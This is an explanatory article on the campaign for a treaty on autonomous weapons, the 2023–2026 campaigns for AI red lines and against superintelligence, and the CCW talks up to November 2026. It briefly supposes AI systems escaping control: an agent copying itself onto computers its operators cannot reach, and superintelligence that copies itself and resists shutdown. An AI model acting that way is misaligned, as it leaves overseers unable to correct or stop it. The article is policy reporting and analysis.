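# The campaign to ban autonomous weapons and the campaigns for red lines against loss of control of AI

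## What the two kinds of campaign ask governments to forbid

Since 2013, Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations, has pressed governments for a treaty on weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. Since 2023, other campaigns have asked governments to forbid artificial intelligence (AI) that could escape human control altogether. Some critics argue that, by warning of extinction, the newer campaigns have drawn attention away from harm that AI is already doing. The critics' main example is the software the Israeli army reportedly used to choose targets in Gaza. Others think the two movements want much the same thing and should work together.

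### Terms

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once someone activates it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. For example, a soldier launches a drone over a road, its sensors match a shape below to a stored profile of a military truck, and the drone dives. Nobody checks whether the shape is a truck or who is standing next to it. Campaigners call such weapons "killer robots", while the usual term in UN documents is "lethal autonomous weapons systems".

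A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or ranks people for attack while a human formally approves each strike. It might search a city's phone records, score each subscriber on how likely they are to belong to an armed group, and pass the highest scorers to an officer for approval. The definition applies whether the officer spends a few seconds or a day on each name. Read literally, a treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover this software, although in practice it can differ very little from an autonomous weapon. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned the Security Council on 24 November 2026 that algorithms reportedly shape more and more life-and-death decisions, including target selection, and repeated his call for negotiations on a binding treaty about autonomous weapons.

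Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system, whether or not anyone intended harm. For example, an AI agent's operators might order it to stop after it has copied itself onto computers they cannot reach.

A red line is meant to prohibit a use of AI, or a behaviour of an AI system, in all circumstances. For example, the rule that no AI system may decide to launch a nuclear weapon makes no exception for emergencies or unusually reliable systems.

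### Stop Killer Robots

Stop Killer Robots, the older campaign, wants a new international treaty that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. It also wants "meaningful human control" over any use of force, which means that a human must understand, decide on and answer for the attack. The coalition grew out of earlier efforts against particular weapons. It formed in October 2012, launched publicly the next year and now has more than 300 member organisations, according to its *About Us* page. Human Rights Watch, which also chairs the campaign that led to the 1997 treaty against landmines, coordinated the coalition until 2021. The steering committee includes Amnesty International, the Dutch peace organisation PAX and the British group Article 36.

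The goals of the campaign to ban autonomous weapons extend beyond the battlefield to policing and border control. The campaign objects that a machine that attacks people based on sensor readings reduces them to data to be processed, which Stop Killer Robots describes as a form of "digital dehumanisation". This objection applies however well the weapons work. Guterres has supported the campaign for years and has called such weapons "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant". Governments have discussed them in Geneva for thirteen years but still have no treaty.

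### The letters of 2023

The campaigns about loss of control began with an open letter to companies. In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signers asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange one quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would enforce.

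The letter eventually gathered 31,810 signatures, but the laboratories went on training larger models. Its request was narrower than its title suggests. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the letter, explained that the institute was not asking anyone to end AI research in general or to withdraw products already on the market. The letter raised loss of control as one worry among several, including propaganda and the automation of jobs, and did not mention weapons.

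Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, published a much shorter statement, a single sentence calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of the leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The sentence put the idea of extinction in front of politicians, but it contains no specific demand, so the chief executives could sign it without changing anything about their companies. In the same release the Center wrote that it was crucial to deal with the harm AI was already causing, and its director, Dan Hendrycks, mentioned misinformation and malicious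 use, but the signed sentence includes none of this.

### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

In September 2025, Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace laureate, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at a UN meeting on the organisation's eightieth anniversary. The call demands lasting prohibitions agreed between governments. Its organisers were the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), a Paris non-profit; The Future Society, which advises governments on AI; and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. More than 200 prominent individuals and 70 organisations had signed it at launch, including ten Nobel laureates and nine former heads of state or ministers, according to Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025).

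By mid-2026, over 300 individuals and over 90 organisations had signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. The signatories include Hinton, Bengio, the economist Joseph Stiglitz, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and Ahmet Üzümcü, who once ran the body that polices the ban on chemical weapons. Employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, as did several people at Tsinghua University in Beijing and the Chinese AI company Z.ai. The Chinese signatures are notable because many people in the field doubt that China and the United States could agree on anything.

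The signatories ask governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make the lines operational by then, with strong means of enforcement. The organisers sort their examples into use prohibitions, which limit what people may do with AI, and behaviour prohibitions, which limit what an AI system may do or be able to do.

| Kind | Subject | What the line would forbid |
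|---|---|---|
| Use | Nuclear command and control | Handing launch authority or critical command decisions to an AI system |
| Use | Lethal autonomous weapons | Deploying or using weapons that kill a human without meaningful human control and clear human accountability |
| Use | Mass surveillance | Using AI for mass surveillance or for social scoring (rating citizens by their conduct) |
| Use | Human impersonation | Deploying systems that lead users to believe they are dealing with a person |
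| Use | Children's safety | Using AI to generate sexual abuse material or to draw minors into hidden or manipulative interactions |
| Use | Large-scale persuasion | Deploying systems that out-persuade human experts in order to manipulate whole populations |
| Behaviour | Cyberattack | Releasing, without controls, AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure |
| Behaviour | Weapons of mass destruction | Deploying systems that help people develop such weapons |
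| Behaviour | Self-replication | Building or deploying systems that can copy or greatly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation |
| Behaviour | Termination | Building systems that people cannot shut down at once if they lose meaningful control of them |

The distinction matters most when someone has to check for a violation. Breaking a use prohibition requires a person to act, as when a commander sends out the weapon or a police force switches on the cameras. A behaviour prohibition can apply to a system that sits unused on its developer's servers, and the only way to find out whether it does is to test the system. The organisers therefore suggest three layers of enforcement. A treaty would set common rules, national regulators would license and audit advanced systems, and an international technical body, modelled on the agency that inspects nuclear facilities, would verify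 compliance.

The division into uses and behaviours is rough. The line on persuasion is listed under uses, although it depends on how capable the system is, and two of the behaviour lines concern a company's decision to release or deploy a system. Only two of the ten lines, those on self-replication and termination, deal with loss of control. The lines on cyberattack and weapons of mass destruction are mainly about people who would use an AI system to hurt others, and the six prohibitions on uses are also about what people do. The Global Call is therefore only partly a campaign about loss of control, although its opening text warns that meaningful human control will become harder to keep.

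The list of red lines includes autonomous weapons, under uses. AFP's *Scientists urge global AI 'red lines' as leaders gather at UN* (2025) mentions them alongside nuclear command among the examples given on the day of the launch. The wording is close to what Stop Killer Robots wants, including the phrase "meaningful human control", but it covers only deployment and use, not development, and only weapons that kill people. The list has no separate entry for decision-support software used in targeting.

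Signing the Call does not commit anyone to very much, however. The organisers write that the campaign "does not focus on endorsing any specific red lines" and leave the definitions to later talks between scientists and diplomats. A person can sign with only self-replicating AI in mind and no view on drones. This openness probably helped to bring together former ministers, human rights advocates and laboratory employees. It also means that governments have never had a text to accept or refuse.

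The organisers report some convergence since the launch. They held six workshops in five countries over six months, and write that the same six subjects came up independently in every one: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and children's safety. This is encouraging for anyone who wants the two movements to combine, but the evidence is fairly weak, because the organisers convened the workshops themselves, for people willing to come and talk about red lines, after publishing their own list of examples.

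### The superintelligence statement

On 22 October 2025, a month after the Global Call, the Future of Life Institute launched a simpler and more drastic demand (O'Brien, 2025, *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*). Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Under the statement, governments should keep the prohibition until scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports building it.

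*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists an unusual mix of signatories: Hinton and Bengio again, the right-wing broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, evangelical leaders, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who once chaired the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. The institute has posted two totals for public signatures, 71,390 on the statement's site and 134,015 on its own page of open letters, probably because the smaller figure is older.

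People disagree about how strict the demand is. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, signed the statement and said that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. That is a generous reading, since the statement calls for a "prohibition", although the prohibition could be lifted if the two conditions were met. The institute also published a poll of Americans, in which 64% thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence, apparently by counting everyone who did not choose the status quo. The 64% figure is a better measure of support for what the statement demands.

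Of these proposals, the superintelligence statement is the furthest from a ban on use, because it would forbid making a system of a certain ability, whatever its intended purpose. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary who signed the statement, explains why in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a commentary for the London defence institute RUSI. He argues that a nuclear weapon is an instrument that cannot improve itself, copy itself or resist being shut down, while a superintelligent system could do all three. He wants Britain to prohibit development on its own soil first and then gather a coalition of states for a global ban. The drone over the road would still count as an instrument in Browne's sense, but campaigners object to it because no person decided on the particular killing.

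### Where the demands stood in late 2026

In 2026 the concern about control moved from open letters into official speeches, but the proposed prohibitions mostly did not. In July, at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, Guterres appealed for worldwide controls on AI and warned about killer robots in the same speech (Global Issues, *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, 2026). Later that month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development, should that ever become necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026), but they did not yet ask for a slowdown.

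Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, gave the most direct official support for red lines in September, when he told the Human Rights Council that governments should agree on international red lines for AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Guterres gave less direct support nine days later. *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that he named "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats, along with the climate crisis and inequality, and warned that isolated voluntary pauses that nobody can verify will not solve the problem.

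On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Norway, Finland, Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and other countries published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026); frontier models are the most capable general-purpose systems. The leaders declared that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control, but they proposed no ban on any use or behaviour. They asked for mandatory testing before release, common standards, shared reporting of serious incidents, and consideration of a new international institution that could verify compliance and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. The American and Chinese governments, whose countries are home to most of the leading AI developers, were not among the initial signatories.

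Campaigners welcomed the text but found it insufficient. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) replied for the Future of Life Institute that the situation was urgent enough to require practical solutions. CeSIA and The Future Society, two of the three organisers of the Global Call, joined AI Safety Connect in a reply of 24 September, *Statement on RSI 2026* (AI Safety Connect, 2026). They recalled the end-of-2026 deadline, then three months away, and asked governments to open negotiations "now" on international thresholds and on an authority to verify them. Their first priority had become a limit on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems build better AI systems. They did not list autonomous weapons among their priorities, though they noted that the list was not exhaustive.

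In November, the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway went a little further, signing a declaration in Paris with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) explicitly names loss of control as a risk and commits the signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing the dangers. The French presidency's version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), includes "verification" among the matters needing immediate results, while the Canadian version lists only transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The addition is welcome because any red line would need someone to verify it, but a common evaluation framework is still some distance from an agreement to forbid the dangers it measures.

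An agreement on red lines by the end of 2026 looks unlikely. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI* predicted an "uphill battle" when the campaign began, and the organisers had described a more modest outcome than their headline demand, either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a joint statement by willing ministers to launch them. Guterres is working to a later date. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported that in November he asked countries for a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, which would mean the end of 2027.

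## Thirteen years of talks on an autonomous weapons treaty

Stop Killer Robots has been asking governments for an agreement for thirteen years, compared with a little over a year for the Global Call for AI Red Lines. By the autumn of 2026, all 128 parties to the relevant UN convention had accepted a draft text on autonomous weapons but had still not promised to make it law.

### From a human rights report to a weapons convention

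In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons before armies deployed them. The researchers doubted that a machine could tell a fighter from a civilian when neither wears a uniform, or weigh the civilians an attack will probably kill against the military value of the target. The laws of war require both judgements. The researchers also worried that a court might be unable to convict anyone for an unlawful killing if the commander could not have foreseen it and the programmer did not intend it.

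Two days later the US Department of Defense issued a directive that allowed autonomous weapons, subject to review by senior officials, as long as commanders and operators could exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Pentagon would decide what level was appropriate. The campaigners wanted control rather than judgment, and diplomats were still arguing over the two words in 2026.

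Stop Killer Robots launched in London in April 2013. A month later Christof Heyns, the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, asked the Human Rights Council to call for national moratoria on testing, producing and using autonomous weapons. The Council might have been a suitable forum for the campaign's wider concerns, but in November 2013 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed, at France's suggestion, to take up the subject.

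The CCW was adopted in 1980 and has separate protocols for different types of weapon. A 1995 protocol bans blinding lasers, and campaigners found it an encouraging precedent because states had agreed to it before the lasers spread. But moving the talks to the CCW also had drawbacks. The convention deals with armed conflict, so policing and border control largely dropped out of the talks, and its parties decide everything by consensus.

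Three years of informal meetings followed. In 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which is open to all of them and made up mostly of diplomats. Thousands of AI researchers had by then signed an open letter calling for a ban, but the group moved slowly. Its main product in its first years was a list of eleven guiding principles, which the CCW parties adopted in 2019 and which do not ban any weapon. Under these principles, international humanitarian law (IHL, the laws of war) applies fully to autonomous weapons, and people remain responsible for what the weapons do because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. Policymakers should also avoid describing the technology as if it were human.

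The campaign put its hopes in the CCW's review conference of December 2021, because the parties usually make their largest decisions at these conferences, which are held about every five years. Many states wanted to start negotiating a treaty, but several military powers, including Russia, the United States and India, did not. The conference gave the experts ten more days of meetings in 2022 to discuss "possible measures".

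### How one state can block a mandate

The CCW decides by consensus, without a vote, so one party's objection blocks a decision even if the other 127 support it. The rule applies to a future treaty and to every step towards it: the agenda, the list of observers, the experts' report and the mandate that defines their work. Because mandates expire, a state that is content with the status quo can withhold its agreement until the last night, when the others have to choose between a weak mandate and none.

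Russia has used these opportunities more than any other state. According to *The story so far*, Stop Killer Robots' own timeline, the formal session of a CCW meeting in November 2022 ended without agreement, and the Russian delegation then insisted that campaigners leave the informal session. In May 2023, when the experts again ran out of time, Russia asked for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) to leave as well, despite protests from a wide range of states. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks, reported that a dispute over observers also pushed the parties' annual meeting of November 2025 into informal mode.

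A serious argument for the consensus rule is that it gives the main producers of autonomous weapons a reason to stay in the talks. A treaty they refused to join would bind mostly countries that do not make these weapons. Under the rule, supporters of a treaty have had to write a text that Russia and the United States can accept, and for a long time they could not.

The talks made a little progress in late 2023, when the parties told the experts to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An "instrument" here can be a binding treaty or a non-binding political declaration. Leaving the choice open was the only way to get both sides to start drafting.

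### Appeals and votes in New York

By then the campaign had started to pursue a treaty outside the Geneva talks. Seventy states delivered a joint statement on autonomous weapons at the UN General Assembly in October 2022, and in February 2023 thirty-three Latin American and Caribbean governments called for urgent negotiations on a treaty. Later that year Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the ICRC, made their first joint appeal on the subject. They asked governments to start negotiating a binding treaty with clear prohibitions and restrictions, and to finish by 2026.

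No country can veto a General Assembly resolution. All 193 UN members sit on the Assembly's First Committee, which votes on disarmament resolutions in the autumn, and the full Assembly votes again around December. Its resolutions are not binding, but they can order reports and meetings. The Assembly adopted three on autonomous weapons between 2023 and 2025. The table lists votes for, against and abstaining, in that order.

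| Resolution | What it ordered or asked for | First Committee | Full Assembly | Against in the full Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (2023) | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| 79/62 (2024) | Consultations in New York, open to all UN members | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 80/57 (2025) | Completion of the CCW experts' draft, "with a view to future negotiations" | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

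Guterres concluded in his 2024 report, which the first resolution had called for, that "time is running out" for preventive action. That April, Austria held a conference in Vienna with 144 states and nearly a thousand delegates, and then put forward the second resolution. Stop Killer Robots complained that a few highly militarised states had made the resolution less ambitious before the vote, which kept formal work on a treaty inside the CCW.

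The second resolution led to consultations in New York on 12 and 13 May 2025, the first UN meeting there devoted to autonomous weapons. Ninety-six states attended. Countries outside the CCW could take part on equal terms, and delegates discussed ethics, human rights and security as well as the laws of war. Guterres and Spoljaric repeated in recorded statements that governments should conclude a treaty by 2026. But the meeting was only consultative, so it could not open negotiations, and drafting stayed with the talks in Geneva.

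The United States voted for the first two resolutions but was one of six states that opposed the third in December 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Israel moved from abstaining to opposing. India opposed the first resolution, abstained on the second and is not listed among the opponents or abstainers on the third. China has abstained every time. Ukraine, Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states also abstained in 2024 (Human Rights Watch, 2024). They have reason to fear Russia and probably did not want to give up a weapon they might need against it. Of these six countries, only Poland abstained again in 2025.

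On the same day in December 2025, the Assembly called for human control and oversight of nuclear command systems that include AI. Only 118 states voted for the resolution, even though a rule against letting AI decide on a nuclear launch is usually considered the easiest red line to agree on. Nine states voted against it, including the United States, Russia, France and Britain, and 44 abstained. Another resolution, on military AI in general, passed by 167 votes to 5 and arranged for informal exchanges in Geneva.

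A fourth resolution on autonomous weapons received 163 votes in favour in the First Committee in the autumn of 2026, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. That was seven more than in the previous year's committee vote.

These large majorities do not amount to 160 votes for a treaty, because a government can support a report, a consultation or the completion of a draft and still resist a binding ban. In *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), Automated Decision Research, the monitoring arm of Stop Killer Robots, used a stricter measure and counted 130 states that had at some point expressed general support for a binding instrument. The group also found that, of the 26 countries that spoke most at the experts' session of March 2026, 13 supported a binding instrument, eight did not, and five had not declared a position.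 Support was therefore lower among the countries that spoke most, and Russia spoke more often than any other country.

### What the draft would ban and regulate

Most supporters want a two-tier treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. They disagree about which weapons to ban. In a September 2023 declaration, the Caribbean governments called for a ban on unpredictable or uncontrollable weapons that use force without meaningful human control, a ban on weapons designed or used to apply force against people, and regulation of all other autonomous weapons. The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots want much the same. France, Germany and several other European states proposed a narrower ban in 2022. It would cover only weapons that cannot comply with existing IHL, so it would forbid very little that is legal today.

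The experts' draft on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) is closer to the milder version. As of 18 December 2025, it had five parts (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025).

Part one defines the weapon as a combination of arms and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person set the target's parameters beforehand, so the definition covers the drone that looks for trucks on a road. Despite the word "lethal", it also includes weapons that only injure people or destroy objects. It leaves out decision-support software.

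Part two restates general law. IHL applies whatever the technology, and its obligations fall on states and people, "not on machines".

Part three would prohibit states from using autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or cannot comply with IHL for some other reason. It would also prohibit them from using a weapon whose effects they cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires, or directing one at civilians. States would have to refrain from making, buying, stockpiling or transferring weapons that cannot comply, apart from the minimum needed for training and developing countermeasures.

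The rule about anticipating effects probably matters most of these in practice. Suppose an army wants to release a drone that searches a district for three days and attacks whatever matches its profile of a military vehicle. The commander does not know which streets it will pass through or who will be in them. Even if the drone is accurate in tests, using it this way might be illegal, because nobody could say in advance what it would hit.

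The rest of part three regulates the weapons that remain legal. The draft calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the Pentagon's term, "judgement", with the campaign's, "control", and makes both depend on the situation. States should keep the weapons under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations. They should limit a weapon's types of target, the duration and area of its operation, and the number of attacks it can make on its own. They should also confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects. A weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, for instance by learning during the operation. People should be able to deactivate it in time, or it should deactivate or destroy itself.

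The third part words most of its control measures with "should", which in a treaty is much weaker than "must". If states made these measures binding, the limits on time and area would achieve much of what campaigners expect from meaningful human control. The three-day search of a whole district would be hard to justify under those limits, while a missile that searches an area of open sea for ships for ten minutes might be allowed.

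Part four covers measures to take before and between battles: legal reviews of new weapons, realistic testing, training for operators, and steps against biased data and automation bias, the tendency of people to trust a machine's output too readily. Part five covers accountability. States must ensure that individuals answer for the use of these weapons within a chain of command, must act to prevent and suppress violations, and must have ways to investigate incidents.

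The draft of July 2026 does not ban autonomous weapons that target people. Austria and the State of Palestine had both proposed such a ban in March 2023, and it is a central demand of the campaign. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) called the draft a strong basis for negotiations but regretted this omission. It found it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack humans without a significant risk of breaking the law. The law also protects soldiers who are wounded or surrendering, and a sensor would have to recognise them from the way a body lies or moves. The ICRC added that such weapons, once they exist, could end up with police forces, armed groups and criminals.

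Their proposed clause would ban autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The wording closely follows the 1997 landmine treaty's definition of an anti-personnel mine. The comparison makes sense because a mine, though a very simple device, also selects its own victim.

The ICRC also wanted to restore a limit from earlier drafts that was missing from the July text. Under this limit, states could use autonomous weapons only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. IHL also allows attacks on civilian objects that an army has put to military use, but that status can change quickly. A bus that carried soldiers in the morning may be an ordinary bus again by the afternoon, and a weapon launched at noon might not detect the change.

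### The final text of September 2026

Support for moving to negotiations grew quickly while the experts worked on the draft. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the text. Automated Decision Research counted 46 such states by the end of that year and 76 by 4 September 2026. Seventy of the 76 belong to the CCW and make up a majority of its parties. Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted 66 in a briefing a few weeks earlier. In March 2026 the expert group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, told Le Poidevin (2026) of Reuters that progress was urgent.

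On 25 August 2026, a week before the experts' last session, Guterres and the ICRC president made another joint appeal, asking for a decision to start negotiations. They called the experts' work "an ideal basis" for negotiations and the November review conference "the clearest path available" to that decision. In 2023 the two institutions had wanted a treaty finished by 2026.

The argument over the definition lasted into the final evening. According to a United Nations transcript of that session, in den Bosch said the group understood the definition to depend on what a system is capable of, and had not adopted proposals to define the weapons by their purpose or primary function. Those proposals would have let a manufacturer avoid the definition by describing an armed drone as primarily a surveillance aircraft. He also distinguished a specific group of targets, such as one formation that the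 soldiers themselves have identified, from a category within which the machine makes its own choice. Weapons that choose within a category remain covered, including the drone that looks for anything shaped like a military truck.

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, according to another United Nations transcript, which records in den Bosch's later remarks to delegates preparing the November conference. Russia, the United States and Israel therefore all accepted a common description of autonomous weapons and a set of rules for them, which had looked unlikely for most of the previous decade. They could accept the text partly because it was not binding and left its future legal status open. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the campaign was still displeased. Nicole van Rooijen, the director of Stop Killer Robots, accused the United States,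 Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text. Lex International, a Geneva group that funds policy work, named the United States, Russia, India and Israel as the main opponents of negotiations.

### The case against a treaty

Opponents of a treaty have a better case than the campaign implies when it talks of obstruction. Türkiye stated part of that case on the last evening of the experts' session. Its delegate praised the text and joined the consensus, on the understanding that the draft creates no new legal obligations and that its references to human judgement and control set no standard beyond existing IHL. The delegate said these references should not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Türkiye also opposed treating the experts' work as a step towards a binding treaty or as the basis for one.

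This position rests on the argument that existing law suffices, which Russia has also made for years. IHL already forbids indiscriminate weapons, attacks on civilians and attacks that would do excessive civilian harm, so an autonomous weapon that cannot respect these rules is illegal now. Opponents of a ban argue that if a weapon can respect them, how it works is no reason to prohibit it. They also argue that a rule tied to a particular technology may become outdated, or outlaw a weapon that would have spared lives.

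The draft gives this argument some support, because its prohibitions mostly repeat existing IHL. The ICRC, on the other side of the debate, made the same observation when it asked for additions so that the text would not "merely restate" the law. But existing law was written for people who make their judgements close to the attack. It sets no numerical limit on how long a machine may search, how large an area it may cover, or how many targets it may strike before someone has to look again. General principles can in theory settle these questions, but two armies could apply them very differently and both claim to be complying.

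States that say existing law is sufficient are also not all bound by the same law. The Turkish delegate noted that Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that, among other things, obliges its members to review new weapons for legality. The United States, Israel and India are not parties either. In the December 2025 draft, states "should" carry out such reviews. By September 2026 this had become "must", which Türkiye accepted only within the limits of each state's existing obligations.

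Another argument, which the United States set out in a 2018 working paper for the experts, is that autonomy could make war less harmful to civilians. Sensors and software can identify and track a target more accurately than a frightened soldier, estimate the damage of a strike in advance, and disable a munition that has lost its target. A robot can also wait before firing, because losing it costs only money, whereas a soldier who fears for his life may fire at a figure in a doorway. On this view, a ban might forbid weapons that would harm fewer civilians while leaving more harmful ones legal.

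How convincing this argument is depends heavily on the target. A warship or a tank has a distinctive shape, and its legal status does not change with a gesture, as a soldier's can, so the American argument looks fairly strong for these targets. The ICRC's own proposals would leave such uses legal. For weapons aimed at people, the argument holds only if machines can recognise surrender, injury and civilian status under fire. Whether they can is partly an empirical question, and better AI may change the answer, but it would not resolve the campaign's objection to digital dehumanisation.

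The military argument for autonomous weapons is that they can react faster than people and work without a radio link. Guns that protect ships from missiles already fire by themselves in some modes, because the crew would react too late. If an enemy jams the connection between a drone and its pilot, the drone either finishes the attack by itself or fails. A country whose enemy uses such drones will be reluctant to give them up, especially since it cannot easily tell from the outside whether the enemy's software has also been restricted. Inspectors would probably want to see source code and training data, but the Turkish delegate asked that nothing in the report require states to share them.

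The United States has favoured voluntary standards over a treaty, beginning with a Political Declaration on responsible military use of AI and autonomy in February 2023. Stop Killer Robots called the declaration "feeble". The declaration's supporters could reply that a military may more faithfully follow a modest rule it has chosen than a strict one it resents, though there is little public evidence either way.

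China has said since 2018 that it favours a ban on the use of fully autonomous weapons, but it defines them so narrowly that hardly any existing weapon would qualify. Among other conditions, the weapon must be impossible to stop once started and able to learn and expand its abilities beyond what people expect. This definition is closer to what the newer campaigns mean by loss of control than to a description of today's drones.

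### Geneva, November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed that it launch negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. Guterres, who leaves office at the end of the year, supported them in a video message to delegates from more than 120 states, asking for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). Pope Leo XIV also called for binding rules, and the ICRC wanted them within a year.

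By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in support of a binding treaty, more than three-quarters of the CCW's parties (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). The campaign's long-running count is higher, at 130, but it goes back years and is not limited to CCW members.

Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal negotiations all week, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on reporting by Politico and NPR. Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union. The other delegations continued the talks informally, which did not require Russia's consent, but they could not make decisions without it.

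The United States proposed five more years of talks about optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Türkiye and Israel also resisted binding rules. France suggested a "hybrid document" with binding and voluntary parts, and Germany spoke of an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. The diplomats did not name China or Ukraine among the opponents. China's record of abstention and Ukraine's 2024 vote suggest that neither was pressing hard for a treaty, but neither seems to have stopped one.

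In the last hours, the supporters softened their demands. A Brazilian diplomat explained that they feared leaving with nothing. The experts' mandate was about to end, and any single state could have blocked a new one. Delegates argued over a few words until after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November.

Under the final decision, the parties will "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons under international humanitarian law, and the experts will report in 2028. The decision does not mention a legally binding instrument. About 100 countries had wanted one, according to Chronicle.lu's *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028*, a Reuters report.

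This is a modest advance on the 2023 mandate, under which the experts had to formulate elements of a possible instrument. Now they are to work on the instrument itself, by a set date. But the word "elaborate" was already in the 2021 mandate, which led to very little, and the instrument may be a set of voluntary guidelines. Whatever the experts write will again need the consent of all 128 parties, including Russia.

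Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but said people could see the glass as half full or half empty, since Guterres had hoped for a binding deal in 2026. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, also quotes the Brazilian ambassador, Frederico Meyer, as saying that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy." A diplomat from another country that wanted new law told Reuters the outcome was disappointing but "could have been much worse".

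Campaigners were harsher. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and van Rooijen said delay puts civilians at risk. Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, thought governments had put the problem off for two more years. The ICRC regretted the outcome. Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute has campaigned against both autonomous weapons and superintelligence, blamed the consensus rule. In the institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), he called the decision an "empty agreement" and urged frustrated states to take the issue "to an assembly where their voices will be heard". He did not name the assembly, but he probably meant the UN General Assembly, where a majority could open treaty negotiations without Russia's consent.

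## What is known about AI targeting in Gaza and later wars

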